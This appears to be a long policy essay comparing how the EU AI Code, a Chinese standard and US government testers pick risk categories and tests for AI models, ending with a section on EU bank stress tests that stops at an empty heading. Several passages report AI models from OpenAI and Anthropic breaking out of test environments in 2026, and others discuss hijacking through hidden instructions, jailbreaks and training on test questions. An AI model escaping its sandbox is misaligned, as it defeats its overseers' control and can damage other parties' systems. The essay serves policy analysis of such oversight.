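| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

A company that has signed must then list other risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, threats to democratic processes, harm to the environment, and sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. It must also consider past incidents and information from the AI Office. The company then decides which of the listed risks are systemic.

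That decision leaves developers a lot of discretion. For example, a developer might find that its chatbot makes millions of lonely teenagers dependent on it and still exclude the risk. It could argue that the harm isn't specific to high-impact capabilities because older, weaker chatbots create the same dependence.

For every risk it identifies, the developer must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the harm's probability and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four required risks, it must also define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. For a risk it has added itself, it may use other criteria if tiers don't suit. OpenAI's public framework seems to fall short of the rule for required risks because it has no tiers for manipulation, although the company may have given the AI Office a fuller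 version.

### How six risks became four

The first draft of the Code listed six risks, according to *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

| Version | Main list | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | Main list |
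| Second draft, December 2024 | The same, with automated research moved into loss of human oversight | Main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | The four risks in the final text | Optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | Four risks | An example to draw on in the search for further risks |

The final text no longer lists automated AI research separately, but it covers some of it under loss of control, which can arise when a model improves itself or builds other models on its own. Research that people still direct fits that category less well. If AI doubles the speed of a company's research while staff remain in charge, as METR thinks may be happening at Anthropic, a developer could argue that nobody has lost control.

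Campaigners had wanted a broader discrimination entry. In its comments on the first draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) objected to the words "large-scale" and "illegal". It warned that "large-scale" could lead developers to neglect small minorities, and it objected to "illegal" because it argued that it was unclear how discrimination law applied to these models. The second draft kept both words and did not count intentional misuse.

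In March 2025 the drafters moved discrimination off the main list, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* recounts. The second draft had required signatories to consider privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent when they looked for additional risks. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from campaign groups, complained that the third draft made this voluntary.

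Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they argued that the Act already requires developers to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and that a code cannot narrow a law that legislators have agreed. They called the attempt to do so "dangerous, undemocratic". They worried, for example, about developers that adopt more extreme political positions or make it easier to manipulate elections. Harmful manipulation, which stayed on the required list, would probably still have covered election manipulation, but might not have covered a developer's political positions unless someone used its model to target people.

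Some critics had worked on the Code, including the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had belonged to three of the four working groups and objected that risks to rights had become optional. Industry was also divided over the change. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* comments criticised the third draft for defining risks outside an established scientific consensus.

The critics won a partial concession in the final text. Developers still do not have to treat discrimination or privacy as systemic risks, but they must draw on them when they list candidate risks.

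### The argument over the word "specific"

The second draft listed the considerations the drafters had used to choose risks, including whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether a developer could assess it, and whether anyone had shown that such an assessment was possible. Discrimination does well on these points. Developers were publishing tests for bias years before the Code existed.

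Discrimination less clearly meets the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, because even a simple program can reject job applicants unfairly. Tech Policy Press thought the drafters were relying on this argument. In a statement published with the final text, the safety chapter's chairs and vice-chairs took a similar view of the law in general, urging the Commission to apply the extra duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

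CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes this reading. It points out that the Act's introduction refers to international work that identified harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as risks, and argues that the drafters had no right to exclude risks the Act had already recognised.

The drafters consider a risk specific to advanced models only if weaker models could not create it, or not to the same degree. A broader reading also includes harms that advanced models make much bigger. For example, a biased model that nobody uses does little damage, but companies build the best models into thousands of products, so the same bias can reach millions of people. The Act's references to reach and fundamental rights support the broader reading, but the word "specific" would mean very little if wide use were enough by itself. Both readings are defensible,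 which is a reason for the legislators or the Commission to settle the question openly instead of leaving it to the drafters of a voluntary code.

It is harder to establish who asked for the change, because the drafters referred to unnamed "respondents" when they explained their revisions in the second draft. Developers certainly benefited, since a shorter list means less work for them, but that doesn't prove they proposed the change.

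Developers have a reasonable argument for treating discrimination differently, but it justifies a lighter duty to fix the problem more than it justifies dropping the duty to test for it. The examples in the second draft involved automated decisions and applications that other companies build on top of a model. The model's developer may not know that a bank is using it to judge loan applications, and can hardly correct how the bank does so. But the developer can measure whether its model treats two otherwise identical applicants differently. The drafters had already addressed this difficulty, writing that for some risks a developer might be able to assess the danger without being able to reduce it.

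### What developers still decide

The developer chooses the tests even for the four required risks. The safety chapter requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" and suggests several, including question sets and trials that measure how much a model helps people. Some tests must be open-ended, to catch behaviour nobody expected. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it.

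The Code sets no common test questions or passing score. The second draft proposed some numerical targets, such as defining an unacceptable level for 100% of the risks a developer identifies. The drafters removed all such indicators from the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and told readers not to expect them back. One developer could test for manipulation with survey questions and another with long conversations between the model and volunteers. Both might satisfy the Code, but nobody could compare their results.

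Developers must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. One is for developers that started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, but couldn't find anyone qualified. They must take the missing evidence into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is a sensible rule in a field with few evaluators, though developers also judge who is qualified.

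The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must have been on the market before the Code's publication or have passed the developer's own full assessment. The developer must also have no reasonable grounds to think the earlier model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant tests, but the developer may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.

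Small increases can add up. In an invented example, outside evaluators examine model A, which scores 50 on a virology test. Model B scores 51, and the developer decides that one point makes no difference, so B needs no outside evaluation. Once B has passed the developer's own assessment, it can serve as the comparison for model C, which scores 52. After ten steps, a model that scores 60 could reach the market even though outsiders had examined only model A. Developers must allow a safety margin for uncertainty, which should end this sequence at some point, but the Code sets no limit on the number of steps.

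The rules are firmer once a model is on sale. Unless the same exception applies, the developer must give outside evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days. These terms are better than several that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed with their assessors, but they cover only models the public can already use.

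The AI Office receives the developer's full safety framework and a report on each model, but developers have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive material. A developer could therefore consider discrimination, decide that it isn't a systemic risk and explain that decision only to the AI Office.

### The first enforcement cases

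According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information and access to models, have a model withdrawn from the EU market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. It can also evaluate models itself and appoint independent experts, under a regulation that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In principle, the Commission could use this power to examine a systemic risk that a developer had left out.

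The AI Office has few people to evaluate models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible has 36 people. The safety chapter's chairs and vice-chairs had wanted 100 in the office's safety unit.

The first big cases concern the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal questions, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission's first requests to developers of advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models in use. Virkkunen said the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On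 9 October the Commission's scientific advisers held a special meeting about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

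The Commission also depends on developers to report incidents. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required after its models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

Loss of control is one of the Code's four required risks, but the AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption puts testing before release outside the Commission's authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out during tests. If the lawyers are right, the law does not cover the conditions in which the most serious known failures of this kind happened.

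Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around ideas such as placing something on the market. It is therefore unclear how the AI Office's powers apply to a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. But the Commission told Soares that the duty to assess systemic risks runs from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. People familiar with the planned investigations similarly suggested to Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

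The Code supports the Commission's view, because its signatories recognise that they should assess risks throughout development, including before release. But a voluntary code can't give the Commission powers it lacks under the Act. The exemption also has a good purpose, since researchers would achieve little if every experiment had to meet the rules for a finished product. That is a weaker justification when an experiment damages another company's systems.

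Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, some of its powers would achieve little. Withdrawing a model from the market has no effect if the model was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer can also reply that it has shut down the model and now uses another. He suggested that regulators specify what they could require instead, such as cutting off models' internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

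California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, instead defines the risks in the law itself and requires each large developer to write and publish its own framework for assessing them. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. This definition leaves out discrimination, and also political manipulation that doesn't lead to such an incident. But the law explicitly covers catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, while it is disputed how far the EU's rules apply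 to such use.

### The case for a required minimum

Under the Code, a developer can't drop any of the four required risks just because it no longer considers that risk important. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its own rules in April 2025, but the framework it wrote to comply with the Code had to address manipulation. Readers can also check a developer's report against the shared list.

No list can cover every risk in advance, so it makes sense to require developers to add to it. They see their models first and may learn of a danger long before a regulator does. For example, OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, but no rule required the company to test for it.

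The main weakness is that developers may assess only the four required risks. Each additional risk obliges a developer to write more scenarios, run more tests and defend another decision, whereas rejecting a risk takes almost no work. The Commission could change this by requiring developers to publish every risk they considered and their reason for rejecting any of them. Developers already have to keep track of key decisions in case the AI Office asks, so this would add little work. If several developers rejected the same risk for the same weak reason, outsiders could argue for adding it to the required list.

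The stakes are also higher when companies share a list. OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion affected only its own models, but moving discrimination off the Code's main list eased the requirements on every signatory. The drafters guarded against a bad decision by publishing their proposals while people could still object, whereas OpenAI announced its decision only after making it.

The list will also need updating. The safety chapter's chairs and vice-chairs recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. Between reviews, the Code relies on developers to add any new dangers they find.

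## How China and the United States set government tests for AI models

The EU's code names four risks that developers must assess, but each developer chooses its own questions and pass marks. China's national standard lists 31 types of risk and sets minimum numbers of questions and pass marks. In the United States, a government agency tests Chinese models and publishes the results. The White House has also written a framework for testing new models before release but has refused to publish it.

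### China's 31 types of risk

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and is aimed mainly at those that could shape public opinion. The website Tech Jacks Solutions classes it as a recommended standard, not a mandatory one. But it was drafted to support the registration of AI services, and regulators can use it as a reference.

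The standard's preface names about 40 organisations that drafted it, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Developers therefore helped write the test for their own products, but anyone can look up which ones did.

| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
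| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, useless answers | 20 |

The company that offers the service writes the questions. It must write at least 2,000, in every language and medium the service supports, and update them at least once a month. The language rule partly addresses the problem Gaikwad found with English-only tests.

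The minimums in the table total only 1,130 questions (17 × 50 + 14 × 20). The company can divide the other 870 among the types as it likes, so it controls much of each type's weight in the final score.

The company also writes two smaller sets of at least 500 questions each. The model should refuse everything in one set and answer everything in the other, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups, gender and health. Without the second set, a company could pass by making its model refuse anything sensitive. An earlier Chinese text, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, already included a refusal test.

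### How a service passes or fails

For the main test, people judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the 2,000. Software such as keyword lists and classifiers also checks at least 1,000 answers. For the refusal tests, people check at least 300 answers from each smaller set.

Here is an invented example, in which a company tests its model, retrains it to be more cautious and tests it again.

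| Test | Pass mark | First attempt | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by people | At least 90% | 930 of 1,000 (93%) | 945 of 1,000 (94.5%) |
| Safe answers, judged by software | At least 90% | 915 of 1,000 (91.5%) | 930 of 1,000 (93%) |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | At least 95% | 282 of 300 (94%) | 291 of 300 (97%) |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | At most 5% | 9 of 300 (3%) | 18 of 300 (6%) |

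The model fails both times because it has to meet every pass mark. On the first attempt, it makes only 282 of the 285 required refusals. After retraining, it makes enough, but it also refuses 18 ordinary questions, three more than the limit. Because one test requires refusals and the other limits them, it is hard to pass both with a crude filter.

The main test is easier to get around because it has no minimum score for each type of risk. If the company writes only 20 questions for each of nine types in the last three groups, those 180 questions make up 9% of a set of 2,000. The model could answer all 180 unsafely and still score 91% if it answered everything else safely. The nine types could include endangering someone's health, the type that best fits advice on self-harm.

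The company can also judge its own model's answers, since the standard doesn't require independent judges. Regulators and outside testing bodies can use the standard's methods, many of which involve inspecting a company's records or interviewing its staff. But the standard sets no separate government test and doesn't specify which results an official must reproduce.

It also suggests that companies train their models on questions that provoke risky answers and then test them again. This is a good way to improve a model, but the test method has no rule against reusing the training questions in the test that decides whether the model passes. A company could therefore score well because its model was trained on the test questions.

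### What the Chinese list leaves out

China's list includes nine types of discrimination, which the EU code's drafters moved off their main list. But China's list has no separate type for help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A recipe for a nerve agent would probably count as "other content prohibited by laws", but a company could fill that type with 50 questions about something else.

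All 31 types describe bad content, and none covers loss of control. A tester cannot learn from answers to set questions whether an AI agent would break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did in 2026. Elsewhere, the standard requires companies to look for backdoors (hidden triggers in a model) and watch for malicious inputs. These checks protect a service from attackers but don't measure what the model itself could do.

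China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, guidance published in September 2025, discusses the dangers of weapons and loss of control but contains no test with a pass mark.

At least one Chinese company has acted on a danger outside the 31 types. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it would delay the public release of GLM-5.3's weights (the files needed to run the model) by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that Chinese companies were getting better at managing such risks. Critics replied that safeguards are harder to enforce once anyone can download and alter a model.

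The list also reflects the interests of the government that issued it. Testing for several of the first eight types, such as harming the national image, protects the state more than the person using the chatbot. A government, like a developer, may be tempted to choose categories that suit it.

### American tests of Chinese models

The American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

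In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. It found that the DeepSeek models were weaker on nearly all of the benchmarks and far easier to jailbreak. They also repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on NIST's website that "American AI dominates".

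CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for censorship. It found the model highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The two governments' tests can conflict, because a refusal that helps a model pass in China may count against it in the United States.

The fullest recent evaluation is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026. CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights when it was released. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on it, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

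The results for safeguards depended heavily on which requests CAISI used. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used a publicly known jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step without an openly malicious purpose. If CAISI had used only the 30 requests, the model's safeguards against hacking would have looked fairly good. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions much more often than the American models did.

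CAISI also hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether they could hijack GLM-5.2. None of the public attacks worked. Against attacks tailored to it, the model did better than other downloadable models but worse than the American ones. Z.ai, the developer, had published no results on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards, so the public got this information from a foreign government.

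CAISI compared the models' safeguards under somewhat different conditions. It tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers rather than through Z.ai's service. That is the right test for people who download the model, since they can remove the safeguards anyway. Z.ai's service may have more safeguards, and CAISI acknowledged that its results might not apply to customers who use it.

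*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. British and American government testers examined the model before Moonshot's planned release of its weights. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result applies only to small, poorly protected systems.

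In CAISI's later report, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The earlier report put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, and the later report doesn't explain the difference. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore mean little unless the testers used the same setup for both.

CAISI also chose its own categories, and it has changed them. Its report on GLM-5.2 has no section on censorship, although the agency had treated censorship as a failure in earlier Chinese models, and the section on scope doesn't explain why. The report also has no section on loss of control. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives the agency's focus as demonstrable risks, such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The models that broke out of their tests in 2026 were American, but the page mentions "covert, malicious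 behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems.

The agency's duties also include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, so it is not a neutral judge of Chinese products. Its conclusions are easier to trust because it publishes its figures, some of which favour the Chinese models, and because outsiders can download those models' weights and repeat the public benchmarks.

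### The framework the White House kept secret

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that developers may submit a model up to 30 days before release, and that the order rules out any compulsory licence. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Six companies signed a separate accord on outside auditors in September.

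Only a few details of the US framework are public. The government uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model is good enough at hacking to need a review, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The framework also exempts lower-cost "open" models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). This exemption may be harmless if the exempt models are weak, but Kimi K3, a downloadable model, can sometimes attack a simple network by itself. Outsiders can't judge the exemption without knowing its cutoff.

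Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the rules, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider wrote that the three had submitted joint edits. One reported request was that the government not interfere when they compare versions of a model during development. But people familiar with the plans told Semafor that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before a White House meeting on 4 August. Both accounts could be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final version.

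*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller developers objected to the secrecy. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-model developers had mostly been left out of the preview, and that groups on the left and right wanted the framework published. A small company that doesn't know the rules can hardly decide whether to volunteer for a review, and can hardly prepare for one as well as its larger rivals.

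The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued to see the documents. In September it narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework and the legal authority for it. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One of the records is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite an agreement with the group.

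The White House has a good reason to hide the benchmark, since a detailed hacking test could help criminals choose or improve their tools. But criminals would gain little from knowing which types of model the framework exempts, who makes the decision or what happens after a bad result. Developers and the public need to know these things to judge whether the government treats every company alike.

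AI developers helped write both governments' rules. Anyone can read China's finished rules and dispute them. The American public has learned about the developers' role mainly from journalists and cannot tell which of the developers' edits the government accepted.

### Public categories and hidden questions

If a tester publishes its questions, anyone can look for mistakes in them and repeat the test. But developers can also train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Two programming tests in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 illustrate the problem. SWE-Bench Verified is public, while PortBench is CAISI's own secret test.

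| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (secret) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |

GLM-5.2 scored 5.7 percentage points below GPT-5.5 on the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, and 36.3 points below it on the secret test, PortBench. Practice on public questions could explain part of the difference. But the tests also measure different skills, because SWE-Bench Verified involves fixing reported problems in existing software and PortBench involves rewriting a program in another language. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on the public test and scored far below it on the secret one, so a large gap between the two results doesn't prove that a developer trained on the public test. Outsiders can't determine the cause because they can't examine PortBench's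 questions.

Secret tests can contain errors that nobody outside finds. The Swiss authorities learned of the worst flaws in their voting system only because outsiders could read its code. A secret test with errors in its answer key could mislead a government for years.

A tester can avoid much of this trade-off by publishing the categories, the pass marks and the results for each category, and hiding only the questions. MLCommons does roughly this with AILuminate's official prompts. A criminal learns nothing new from a category name such as "help with chemical weapons", but a critic can use the published list to notice that the test has no category for loss of control. Developers might neglect harms that are not on a public list. To discourage this, the tester could reserve a few questions for unannounced categories and name those categories afterwards.

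China publishes its categories and pass marks, but companies write the questions for their own models. Each developer knows exactly what its model will be asked, while outsiders usually can't check whether the questions are any good. Monthly updates don't solve this when the same company writes the replacements. A regulator could fix it by adding a second set of questions in the same 31 categories and keeping them secret from the companies.

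Even hidden questions go out of date, and some leak. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so their developers never received its questions. But it accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so those questions left its control. A tester who wants to keep questions secret when using cloud services needs either a promise that nobody will store them or a regular supply of new ones.

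A tester with 2,000 questions could replace 500 of them every year and publish the old ones. Outsiders could then check each question within four years of its first use, and developers would gain little by training on the published questions because those would no longer count. The remaining 1,500 questions would still let the tester compare this year's models with last year's. The tester would have to keep the most dangerous questions secret even after retiring them, but could show them to independent experts with security clearance.

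Statistics can also link tests that share only some of their questions. CAISI uses item response theory, which estimates how hard each question is and how able each model is from which models solved which questions. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has a 50% chance, a model 400 points ahead has about a 91% chance. The method works only if the questions measure much the same ability. CAISI and its British partner based Kimi K3's rating on ExploitBench alone, and warned that this rating was less certain than the others.

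### Matching the test to the people who write it

Governments can let others write some of the tests. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compare four arrangements: a government institute writes a test alone, the institute writes it with hired experts, the institute or a developer funds outsiders to write it independently, or a developer writes its own.

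One proposal is to choose who writes the test in two steps. The first is to identify who could write it, given the expertise, money, secret information and model access it requires. The second is to choose among those candidates by asking who would be quickest, who is independent enough, and whether a public body could tell if the test was bad.

The memo recommends, for example, that a government institute write the test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because that test may need classified information and deep access to the model. Testing whether a model helps people misuse public knowledge of biology takes specialists but few secrets, so the memo recommends that governments fund several outside groups to write such tests, and perhaps require developers to write some that others can verify. It recommends the same for tests of hacking that need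 only ordinary access to a model.

The memo therefore supports a different approach to hacking tests from the one the White House took, although classified material may be more useful now that models can find unknown flaws in real software. A government could keep one secret benchmark for the most dangerous abilities and pay outsiders to write published tests for the rest. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another American approach, a draft method that helps each organisation build its own evaluation. That method could suit a hospital buying a chatbot, but it won't give regulators results they can compare across developers.

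Some of the memo's writers work for Apollo Research, SecureBio and the UK's AI safety institute, all of which could gain money or influence from its advice. The memo's reasoning doesn't depend on who benefits, but it covers the conflicts of interest of developers and outside testers in much more depth than those of governments. China's first group of risks and the American agency's duty to promote national dominance suggest that a government's independence also needs checking.

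Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to register their safety tests in advance, so that public bodies can see which harms nobody is testing for. Governments could also publish the categories they plan to cover before they test a model. If CAISI had done this for GLM-5.2, readers would know whether it had never planned to test for censorship or had dropped the category later.

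## How Europe's bank stress tests left out government default

European regulators set the scope of the 2010 and 2011 bank stress tests, and they left out the danger that worried investors most, that a government would fail to repay its debts. They did so even though a regulator may seem the safest party to set the scope, since it doesn't sell the product it tests. Binance, by contrast, had helped choose what its own accountants would check.

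### How a stress test works

A stress test estimates whether a bank could survive an economic crisis. An authority sets a scenario, such as a recession with high unemployment and falling house prices. Each bank, or its supervisor, then calculates how much the bank would lose and how much capital it would have left. Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators compare capital with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. A bank with €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 10%.

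The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), a body of national regulators, coordinated the 2010 test. It covered 91 banks with 65% of the EU banking system's assets, according to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010). In the harsher scenario, EU economic output after two years was about three percentage points below the main forecast. Banks had to keep a Tier 1 capital ratio of at least 6%, which counts only the capital that absorbs losses best. Seven banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. CEBS called the results "rather reassuring" but noted that some banks had passed partly because of government support.

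### Two values for the same bond

Governments borrow by selling bonds, and banks are among the main buyers. By 2010 investors feared that Greece, and perhaps other countries, would be unable to repay. The CEBS scenario included a fall in bond prices of 23.1% for Greek bonds, 12.8% for Irish ones and 4.7% for German ones. But CEBS required banks to apply these falls only to their trading book, which holds bonds they intend to resell. They recorded no loss on government bonds in their banking book, which holds longer-term investments.

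The accounting distinction has a sensible basis. Suppose a bank pays €100 for a bond and the market price falls to €77. If the bank plans to sell the bond next week, it has lost €23. If it keeps the bond until the government repays the full €100, it loses nothing from the fall in price. But that outcome requires the government to repay in full and the bank not to need the money sooner.

In an invented example, a bank has €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets. It owns €30 billion of Greek bonds, €5 billion in the trading book and €25 billion in the banking book. The table leaves out the bank's other losses and income.

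| Bonds that lose 23.1% | Loss | Capital left | Ratio | Result at a 6% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading book only | €1.2 billion | €8.8 billion | 8.8% | Pass |
| All Greek bonds | €6.9 billion | €3.1 billion | 3.1% | Fail |

The split in this example is close to the real one. In *EU banks and sovereign debt exposures*, written for the OECD, Blundell-Wignall and Slovik calculated that about 83% of the government debt held by EU banks was in the banking book.

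CEBS disclosed in its report that the test excluded government default. In the harsher scenario, CEBS raised the probability of default for companies and households but left it unchanged for governments, "for consistency with the assumption of no government default".

Banks did not plan to keep all the bonds in the banking book until repayment, either. Andrea Enria chaired the European Banking Authority (EBA), which replaced CEBS in 2011. In *Results of bank recapitalisation plan*, Enria (2011) reported that banks outside Greece classed 43% of their government debt as held to maturity and 41% as "available for sale". The argument that a bank can wait for repayment is much weaker for bonds it may sell.

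### Banks that passed and then needed rescue

*Seven banks fail Cebs stress tests* reported that all seven banks that failed in 2010 were in Germany, Spain and Greece, so Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish Banks both passed. By the end of that November, Ireland had to accept an international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses. In the 2011 test, the average capital ratio of the three Irish banks fell to −0.1% before counting new capital, which means the scenario would have wiped out their capital.

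Government bonds explain little of this. Irish banks' holdings of Irish government debt equalled only 26% of their Tier 1 capital, according to Blundell-Wignall and Slovik. A 12.8% fall in the value of all of that debt would have cost them about 3% of that capital. Their main problem was property loans, which the 2010 test covered, but the test assumed losses that turned out to be far too small. A regulator can therefore include a danger in a test and still miss it by making the scenario too mild.

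In July 2011 the EBA tested 91 banks and published results for 90. The threshold was 5%, but it counted only core Tier 1, a narrower kind of capital. Eight banks failed, with a total shortfall of €2.5 billion, according to the European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) described the eight as relatively small.

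This time banks did have to set money aside for government bonds in the banking book, based on each government's credit rating. For the lowest rating short of default, the EBA assumed a 36.15% chance of default and a 40% loss if the government defaulted. For a €100 bond, a bank set aside about €14.50 (100 × 0.3615 × 0.40). That is a reasonable estimate of the average loss, but a stress test is supposed to show what happens if things go badly, and on the EBA's assumptions the bank would lose €40 in a default.

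The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed easily, ending the harsher scenario with a capital ratio above 10%, twice the threshold. In October 2011 governments had to rescue it. Dexia sold its Belgian bank for €4 billion, and the rescue plan included a state guarantee for borrowing by the rest of the group.

Dexia owned a lot of debt from troubled governments and depended on short-term loans from other financial firms, which stopped lending to it. The 2011 test left out government default, and it made borrowing more expensive but assumed that banks could still borrow. These two gaps made Dexia's result misleading, and they were connected because lenders who worried about its bonds had a reason to withdraw their money.

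### Market prices and a higher threshold

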